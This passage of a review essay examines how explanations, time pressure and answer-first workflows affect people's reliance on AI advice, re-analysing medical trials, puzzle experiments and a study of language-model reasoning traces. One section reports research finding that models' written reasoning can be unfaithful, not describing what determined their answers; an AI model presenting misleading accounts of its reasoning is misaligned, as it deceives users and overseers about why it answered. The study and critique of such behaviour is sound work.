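Khanna and colleagues also estimate the effects in dollars. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 for each diagnostic error. They also assume that the effects on students choosing medicines carry over to doctors, and that each percentage point of accuracy prevents errors in 1% of diagnoses. They value giving everyone explanations at $1.82 billion a year, but their assumptions give $181.5 billion, a hundred times as much. The other draft estimates that better rules about when to explain could save $440 million a year.

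A more basic problem is that the paper overestimates the value of selective explanations. It values explaining to only the less accurate half of users at $2.59 billion, more than explaining to everyone, because that half gained 4.7 points on average. But the other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain across all users would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everyone.

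The proposal to explain only when the AI is confident needs the same correction, because a gain of 4.4 points on 52% of cases is about 2.3 points overall. The AI was right on 74.4% of those cases, barely more often than on the rest, so its confidence was a poor guide to when an explanation would be safe. Selective explanations may still be a good idea, but these calculations don't support them.

### A biased model and hospital clinicians

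An earlier trial of practising clinicians found little sign that explanations made the effects of bad advice worse. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. Each participant read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

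According to The Hospitalist, clinicians judged nine cases in a fixed order, the first two without help, the next six with an AI's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with image-based explanations, which showed what in the X-ray had influenced the model.

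| Condition | Accuracy compared with the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | about −9 points |

The explanations increased the standard model's benefit by 1.5 points. With the biased models, they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians had lost, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports as not significant.

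This failure is more surprising than the one in China because, according to the University of Michigan, where Jabbour worked, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most of the students in the husky experiment noticed a similar clue, the snow in the photographs, but they were judging the classifier itself, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing patients. The clinicians also saw only six AI predictions, from a mixture of good and bad models, so they had little chance to recognise a pattern.

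The type of explanation may account for the different results with bad advice. GPT-4o's explanations gave readers new reasons to agree with a treatment, while the image explanations only highlighted the regions that influenced the model's output. Highlighted regions are easier to ignore, and the clinicians may have ignored many of them. The experiments also defined bad advice differently, since Khanna and colleagues sorted individual recommendations by whether they were right, while Jabbour and colleagues compared whole models.

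### Annotated brain scans

A more recent trial appears more favourable to visual explanations, but its best-known result compares annotated advice with no advice. The trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and described in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), involved 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants, who were physicians from other specialties and medical trainees. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to describe the same trial, adds that the participants came from ten countries.

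Each person looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with an AI's predictions, and with predictions plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

When participants had correct advice with annotations, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as when they had no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For example, that would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. This comparison excludes the trial's advice-only condition, so it can't show what the annotations added. It also excludes incorrect advice, which annotations might have made more convincing.

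In the one comparison Yesil reports between annotated and plain predictions, which measured satisfaction, participants rated the annotated ones as slightly more useful, by 0.12 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.20). Correct annotated advice did not save a significant amount of time compared with no AI (1.8 seconds, p = 0.071).

A smaller study provides the missing comparison on a similar task. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons read the scans without AI first, even the first increase may be partly due to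 seeing them a second time.

The CT trial also found that participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so participants had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Always showing the case for a recommendation can mislead people. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation with the user's current trust in the AI. The system gave reasons to accept its advice when trust was low, and counter-explanations, or reasons the advice might be wrong, when trust was high.

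The study tested this on medical doctors and lay people. The doctors, 20 in each condition, chose between four diagnoses for synthetic patients described by age, sex and symptoms. The lay people, 30 in each condition, answered school science questions with two options. Everyone worked through 30 problems in a two-step workflow, then saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

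The researchers simulated the AI. For each problem, they picked a random confidence level between 50% and 95% and made the AI right with that probability, so its stated confidence was accurate on average. Some of the lay participants saw an overconfident version instead. The version with accurate confidence was right on 71% of problems, slightly less often than doctors working without help (74%).

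Before trying any explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors' trust in the AI predicted their behaviour. Among cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI at first, over-reliance was 26% when trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Under-reliance was 68% when trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so it may not have caused these differences, but they are much larger than the weak link between trust and behaviour in most questionnaire studies would suggest. One likely reason is that the researchers asked about trust just before the next decision.

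Matching the explanation to the user's trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several settings, so the typical benefit would be smaller. Making users pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not help with under-reliance. The approach also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI.

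A hospital would find this approach difficult to copy. It depends on measuring how much the doctor trusts the system, and the researchers could not estimate this well enough from behaviour alone, so they had to ask participants after every case. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while a doctor may wait weeks for an outcome or never learn it. A doctor's high trust may also be justified, in which case a counter-explanation could lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

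### Withholding advice and disclosing limits

Some systems could instead withhold advice that is likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed patients and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Some clinicians worked alone, some saw all of an AI's predictions, and some saw the predictions left after researchers withheld a potentially harmful subset. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice. However, it also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had (false negatives), perhaps because some took a missing warning as reassurance.

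Another possibility is to tell people how reliable the model is on cases like the one they are judging. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed this kind of information to 418 members of the UK public, not clinicians, who each assessed an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each lesion came with a melanoma score, a heat map of the image and a reliability score from 0 to 100. The reliability score compared the model's internal processing of the image with its processing of similar training images, and a low score indicated an unfamiliar case.

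Everyone saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The introduction differed between five groups. One group saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident ones, one saw both, and one saw neither. The fifth saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly, even though the lesion was the same.

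Only this last disclosure reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case ratings matched the model's performance, and the match did not improve over the 15 cases. The set of lesions people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues asked for ratings rather than medical decisions, so they measured trust but not reliance.

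## Alien-medicine puzzles with and without a clock

An explanation that takes ten seconds to read may help an emergency doctor on a quiet afternoon but get in the way when the waiting room is full. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied how time pressure changes the way people use AI advice that comes with explanations. Lay people prescribed medicines to fictional aliens, and the researchers recorded whether each decision was right and how long it took.

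### The puzzle and its timers

Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. In the paper's example, the alien is thirsty, bloated and vomiting, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog means low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Brain fog also means broken bones, and broken bones with thirst and vomiting call for vitamins. Both medicines are acceptable, but tranquillisers are the better choice because they treat four symptoms and vitamins treat only three. Participants earned one point for the best medicine, half a point for an acceptable but second-best one, and nothing for any other.

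A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. Its explanation named the intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, such as low blood pressure. Participants could use this to quickly check that the medicine was acceptable, but not that it was the best. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits has the same limitation.

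Swaroop and colleagues counted choosing the AI's medicine as over-reliance if that medicine was second-best or wrong, even when the participant would have made the same mistake without advice.

The clock was two timers. One counted down the whole session. The other gave 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. Nothing happened to people who overran. Sessions without timers were just as long, so the clock changed how hurried people felt without changing how much time they had.

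There were four conditions:

- no advice
- advice first, with the recommendation and explanation on screen from the start
- a two-step workflow, in which people answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could revise (with the clock on, the timer gave them 20 seconds for this)
- a mixture, with one of the other three arrangements picked at random for each alien

Participants received $7, and the best performer in each condition won another $3. They did not learn whether their answers were right.

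### Switching the clock on and off

In Experiment 1, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the clock on in every other shift.

| Experiment 1 | Score, no clock | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Score, clock | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
| Advice first | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Two-step | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
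| Mixture | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |

The researchers expected the clock to increase over-reliance among people who saw advice first, but the rise from 51% to 56% could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Earlier shifts affected how people worked in later ones. People who started without a clock took their time in that first shift. Those who had already worked a shift with the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, and behaved much as they had under pressure. The averages for shifts without a clock combine both groups, which makes the clock's effect look smaller than it was.

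Testing the same people in both conditions normally helps because differences in skill cancel out, but it only works if the effect of the first condition doesn't carry over into the second. Swaroop and colleagues think people had learned a quick way of doing the puzzles and kept using it. Practice probably contributed too, since anyone who reached the third shift had already spent ten minutes on the puzzles. If the habit is real, staff at a hospital that introduces a tool during its busiest weeks might keep using it hastily when things calm down.

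### One clock setting per person

Experiment 2 avoided the problem by giving each of its 316 participants a single 20-minute session, either with the clock throughout or without it.

| Experiment 2 | Score, no clock | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Score, clock | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
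| Two-step | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without a clock, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance. With the clock, people who saw advice first were faster than the two-step group (p = 0.02) and followed more of the flawed advice (p = 0.04). They also over-relied more than people who saw advice first without a clock (59% against 41%, p = 0.008). Yet their score was not significantly lower than those of the other groups with advice.

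Over-reliance rose 18 points but scores fell only three, partly because only 40% of the recommendations were flawed and half of those still earned half a point. If the extra acceptances were split evenly between second-best and wrong advice, they would lower the score by about five points at most. Hurried people may also have accepted more of the best advice, which would have offset some of the loss. The paper gives no figures for under-reliance, so readers can't work out whether hurried people were worse at telling good advice from bad.

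People without advice lost 15 points when timed, far more than people with advice. Only about 40 people worked without advice in the two clock settings combined, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

Some people consistently followed flawed advice more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more over-reliant half and a less over-reliant half, and found that a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten (p < 0.0001). The less over-reliant half achieved complementary performance, and the other half did not. This difference mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the rest.

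The comparison is not quite fair, though, because it sets the less over-reliant half of the people who got advice against everyone who got none. People without advice have no over-reliance rate to sort them by. The less over-reliant participants may also have been better at the puzzles to begin with.

### Counting the cases as well as the errors

With the clock on, the two-step group scored two points higher than the advice-first group but took 14 seconds longer per alien. Which method is preferable depends on speed as well as accuracy, since someone with 20 minutes would get through fewer aliens using the two-step method.

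| Illustration: 20 minutes of work | 60 seconds a case, 80% accurate | 40 seconds a case, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases finished | 20 | 30 |
| Right | 16 | 21 |
| Wrong | 4 | 9 |

The faster method produces five more right answers and five more errors. If a right answer gains g and an error costs c, the slower method is better when

16g − 4c > 21g − 9c

which simplifies to c > g. Someone sorting holiday photographs should work fast, and someone prescribing a drug with dangerous side effects should slow down.

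This calculation assigns no penalty to unfinished cases. If 30 patients are waiting and each one left unseen adds a penalty of w, the slower method also has to make up for the ten patients it doesn't reach, so it is better only when c > g + 2w. Emergency medicine is difficult for designers of these tools because both errors and delays can do serious harm.

By the same rough arithmetic, at the average speeds under the clock, someone who saw advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, earning 21.7 points and missing 7.6. Someone using the two-step workflow would treat about 22, earning 16.6 and missing 5.2. The two-step workflow would be worth its extra time only if missing a point did more than twice as much harm as earning one did good. Without the clock, both groups would treat between 15 and 16 aliens and earn about 12 points.

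### The experiment that separates the explanation from the advice

Swaroop and colleagues always showed the recommendation and the explanation together, so their results show how time pressure changes people's use of explained advice, but not whether the explanation itself helped or hurt. People who saw advice first may have sped up because the explanation let them check the recommendation quickly, or because they copied the recommendation without reading the explanation. The researchers raise the lack of an advice-only condition as a question for later research.

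A suitable experiment would cross the two factors. Some people would see the recommendation alone and others would see it with an explanation, and within each group half would have a clock. Everyone would get the same recommendations on the same cases. For any outcome, the effect of interest would be

(explained − advice-only, with clock) − (explained − advice-only, without clock)

The researchers would need to calculate this for accuracy, seconds per case, over-reliance and under-reliance.

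If people experience an explanation mainly as more to read, a time limit should make it more of a burden and worsen the information overload suspected in the apartment experiments. But an explanation should become more valuable under time pressure if it gives people a quick way to check the answer, as the highlighted paths did in the hard mazes. An explanation that names one symptom seems more likely to do this than a paragraph of argument.

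Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, came close to running this experiment. They asked 302 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the task that Schemmer and colleagues had used. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw words highlighted with LIME, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written in January 2025. Everyone followed a two-step workflow and judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

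- 50 cents for each right answer
- 50 cents for each right answer, minus 80 cents for each wrong one
- 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds

The AI was right on half the reviews. Overall, people who saw written explanations were more accurate than people who saw highlights or only the verdict (p < 0.001 for each).

The time limit undid much of this benefit. It reduced the average time per review from about 30 seconds to 20, so people hurried more than they needed to. In the group with written explanations, it also lowered both relative AI reliance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and relative self-reliance (p = 0.009). Haduong and Smith attribute this to people relying more on the AI when hurried. That would explain why they gave up more of their right answers, but not why they accepted fewer corrections. Since both measures fell, it seems more likely that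 people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

The time limit had no comparable significant effect on the groups with highlights or the verdict alone. This is weak evidence that pressure does the most damage when there is an argument to read. A significant drop in one group and a smaller one in another don't establish that the drops differ, and Haduong and Smith's regression models include no term for the combination of pressure and explanation. Each person also saw only four right and four wrong recommendations under each scheme, and their first answers were little better than guesses, so each measure depends on about two reviews per person.

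The deduction for wrong answers made people spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but it hardly affected accuracy. A study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the extra time.

### When in the decision the pressure falls

A time limit can apply when people form their own view, when they weigh the advice, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each phase separately. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated quantities, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Giving people more time for the final decision made them more likely to follow the AI.

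At that last stage, time pressure made people keep their own answers, whereas it made Swaroop and colleagues' advice-first group follow flawed advice more often. One explanation that fits both results is that hurried people do whatever takes the least effort. That would mean accepting advice if it is there from the start and keeping their own answer if they have already given one. Neither experiment tested this directly.

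Less time to look at the case also leaves people with a worse answer of their own. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and had unlimited time to reconsider. They changed their decision on 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten.

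Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they also note that people with two seconds made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the system more often. They may have been no more willing to defer to it in any given disagreement. Shorter viewing didn't significantly increase the harm from the system's errors (p = 0.29), but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect.

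A timer also increased experts' reliance on AI advice in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Without the timer, they tended to stay closest to the AI's estimate when it matched their own earlier mistake. The timer appeared to weaken this tendency, perhaps because they had less opportunity to favour advice that agreed with them.

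Relying more on an aid under time pressure can also help. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that, in a simulated drone search for targets, time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. People with plenty of time often overrule a good aid and do worse than the aid would have done alone.

Other experiments have not found that benefit. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only those working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance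 in either case, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Rieger and Manzey conclude that advice protects people from time pressure only if it comes second. In the alien puzzles, though, scores fell by three points with a time limit whether advice came first or second. But people could overrun the 60 seconds they had for each alien, while the time for inspecting luggage was fixed. Rieger and Manzey also tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to their result. In a later luggage study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were slightly less accurate with an aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). None of these aids came with explanations.

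### Making people answer first

Researchers use a two-step workflow to measure reliance, and designers also use it to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. If so, a better explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it. They tested three designs meant to make people think first, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One asked people to answer before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

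These prompts reduced over-reliance compared with displaying explanations alone. But participants liked them less and trusted the system less. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, so the people who need prompting the most may benefit the least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate this friction, but expects consumers to abandon systems that impose it.

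Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether students would graduate or drop out. The 298 people who finished the study saw 15 students each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Half saw the advice immediately, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. Within each half, some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw the three facts about the student that best supported it.

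The two-step workflow increased over-reliance (p = 0.001). The regression estimate implies that it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%, so someone who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong advice would accept about 51%. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. People in the two-step groups also took longer to complete the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

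Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's. Or some people may have made the same mistake as the AI and then been reassured by its agreement. The over-reliance figure includes both people who gave up a right answer and people who had been wrong all along. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance would separate the two groups, but only when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. The study also had only four cases with wrong advice, and no money depended on participants' answers.

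Spillner and colleagues also asked people to rate their trust in the AI once, after the last student. These ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people had agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, but lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 among people who saw the advice immediately. A researcher relying on the questionnaire could have concluded that explanations build trust or damage it, depending on the workflow, but explanations had no clear effect on over-reliance in either.

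Several differences between the studies may explain why Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit and Spillner and colleagues did not. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of prompt and compared them with a display of explained advice, while Spillner and colleagues tested only the two-step workflow, with and without explanations. The effect probably also depends on what people would do otherwise, since having to think helps someone who would have copied the AI but does little for someone who would have studied the case anyway. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that their puzzles were unfamiliar enough to make everyone think hard, which would explain why the two-step workflow made no clear difference until they added the clock.

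Radiologists also have views of their own. According to Spillner and colleagues, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their findings before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with it. Agreeing less improves their decisions only if the advice they reject is wrong.

On this evidence, a two-step workflow is a reasonable choice when people can form a useful opinion alone, tend to copy advice when hurried, and have the time. However, it can't be counted on to prevent over-reliance. If it helps people learn, it could be worth using even where it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

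Designers could also have people answer first only on difficult cases. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed condition under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that the more over-reliant people scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. On easy puzzles they did equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposed a related scheme, giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low. However, a real system would have to identify the difficult cases itself, and it would still rush people through cases where it was highly confident but wrong.

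## Written arguments and reasoning traces from language models

Asking people to answer first works only if they can form a useful opinion of their own. People often ask language models about things they can't work out themselves, so they have little to judge except the text that comes with the answer. That text may be an argument for the answer, written afterward, or a reasoning trace, the intermediate text some models write before they answer. Several papers from 2026 conclude that such text mostly persuades people, whether or not the answer is right, but their results support that conclusion less firmly than their abstracts suggest.

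### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem asks for the value of

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

and offers four choices, of which π²/4 − 2 is correct. The solution depends on a trick. Since x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, the awkward 1 + eˣ drops out, and what remains is the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. Someone who remembers a little calculus can follow that argument, but few people would find it.

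Palod and colleagues chose high-school graduates as participants because they had the background to read a solution but probably not the skill to produce one. People who can solve a problem can check the answer without reading the explanation, so a study that includes many of them partly measures what they already knew. The participants also needed some mathematics, since otherwise they would find every explanation equally hard to understand.

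Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces people can read. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose this even split because people who accept every answer from a nearly perfect model appear to have good judgement. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 for taking part, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

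The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, and a fifth read arguments both for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

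| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Supporting argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

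The paper also reports precision and recall, which imply slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers: about 53% with the answer alone, 55% with a trace, 58% with a supporting argument and 47% with arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

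### What the numbers support

The paper's headline measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. If people accept a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, and half the answers are right, then

false trust = w / (r + w)

False trust can therefore fall while over-reliance stays the same, as long as people accept more right answers. This happened with reasoning traces, where acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed.

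Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, yet they write in their introduction that traces and supporting arguments significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute this result to participants knowing too little to tell whether an answer was right when they saw only the answer, which implies that the explanations helped.

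Two-sided arguments and reasoning traces improved discrimination by the same amount, with both groups judging 60.4% of the answers correctly, so the claim that only two-sided arguments improved it doesn't fit the results either. The group with summaries, like the two-sided group, accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper states that only the two-sided group did. Only the supporting argument clearly increased acceptance of wrong answers, by under four points.

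None of these differences is well established. The results come without significance tests, and each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, a difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Two-sided arguments reduced over-reliance by seven points in the study, but the true effect could be anything from a 21-point reduction to a seven-point increase. The improvements in discrimination were about 15 points, with a margin of error of 19. The best-supported result is that people accepted right answers more often when shown a trace (an increase of roughly 2 to 28 points), but this is one comparison among many, and each person's judgements are probably correlated, which widens the margin. To detect a seven-point fall in over-reliance reliably, the study would have needed more than 180 people per condition.

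If the averages are nevertheless right, the better format depends on how often the model is right. People who saw traces accepted about seven percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw two-sided arguments, but also about seven points more of the wrong ones. When half the answers are right, these differences cancel out. If the model were right on 90% of problems, people who behaved the same way would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. Both would be worse than accepting every answer, which would be correct 90% of the time.

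The study also only partly removed the effect of people's own knowledge. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it judged 80% of R1's answers correctly with no explanation. The study was designed to examine cases where people could not solve the problem. When participants said this was so, they judged 46.7% correctly from the answer alone, slightly worse than chance, compared with 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with traces. Two-sided arguments did better than traces only when people thought they might solve the problem given time (64.0% against 61.7%), and both differences between arguments and traces are tiny for a study of this size.

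### Whether a trace records the model's computation

Palod and colleagues argue that people should not read a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, although it looks like one. They cite experiments in which models produced correct answers from traces with no meaningful content, and others in which models' written reasoning was unfaithful, meaning it did not describe what had determined the output.

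Users often assume that a language model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses described, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions and links to sources encouraged this belief. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected it. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

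Palod and colleagues' participants were no better at recognising a real trace. After each problem, the researchers asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the supporting arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet the supporting arguments were not a record of R1's reasoning, because a different model wrote them after being told the answer and instructed to justify it. The ratings seem to measure how clearly a text reads.

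For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, though, faithfulness matters less than it may appear. Suppose a model recognises the integral from its training data, recalls the answer and then writes out a valid derivation. The derivation misrepresents how the model got the answer, but it still proves that the answer is right, and a reader who can follow it can accept the answer on that basis. Faithfulness matters more to a developer, who wants to know whether the model will solve the next integral as well.

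People who can't follow the derivation have to go by their impression of the text, and here that impression seems to have been slightly informative. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer, but participants treated it as strong evidence. This still helped them, as they judged 66.7% of the answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful and 55.8% when they found it helpful. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

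### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations are meant to give readers the doubts that a supporting argument leaves out. Palod and colleagues compare them to a peer review that lists a submission's strengths and weaknesses and leaves the decision to the editor. They borrowed the idea from a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues describe as small, with 16 participants per condition.

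The integral is an example of the format applied to a correct answer. The case for the answer gives the derivation. The case against it warns that someone might mistake an even function for an odd one, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong, though R1 had made none of these mistakes. DeepSeek V3 had to write up to 250 words on why the answer might be incorrect, and because there was no error to report, it listed mistakes that a solver could have made. A mathematician would see at once that these are hypothetical, but a reader who can't tell a possible error from an actual one learns only that the answer could be wrong.

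This doesn't seem to have made people reject more answers overall. The two-sided group accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the group with no explanation, but more of the answers it accepted were right. If the improvement is real, perhaps the model found better objections to wrong answers than to right ones, though the researchers didn't check this. The experiment also can't show whether the benefit comes from weighing two cases or just from reading criticism, because no group saw only the arguments against each answer. The two-sided texts could also be twice as long as the supporting arguments.

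Srinivasan and Thomason's system showed doctors reasons against its advice only when their trust was high, to keep them from accepting the advice too readily. The two-sided format shows such reasons to every reader, including those who already doubt a correct answer.

### Shapes and arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations on two kinds of reasoning and got different results. They claimed a general "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of the paper, in April 2026, but dropped that claim in the August revision and concluded that no one kind of support was consistently best.

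Their visual task was a set of RAVEN matrices, in which people look at a grid of shapes, work out the rule behind it and choose the missing piece from eight options. In a first study, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The main analysis covers 206 cases in which the student and the AI first disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time after seeing its answer, and this figure was the same after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after they saw the explanation. Across the study, explanations made students more confident but not more accurate.

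Students' confidence in their first answers was much more clearly related to whether they adopted the AI's answer. They adopted it 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own answer and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. Relying on confidence this way makes sense only to the extent that it matched their accuracy.

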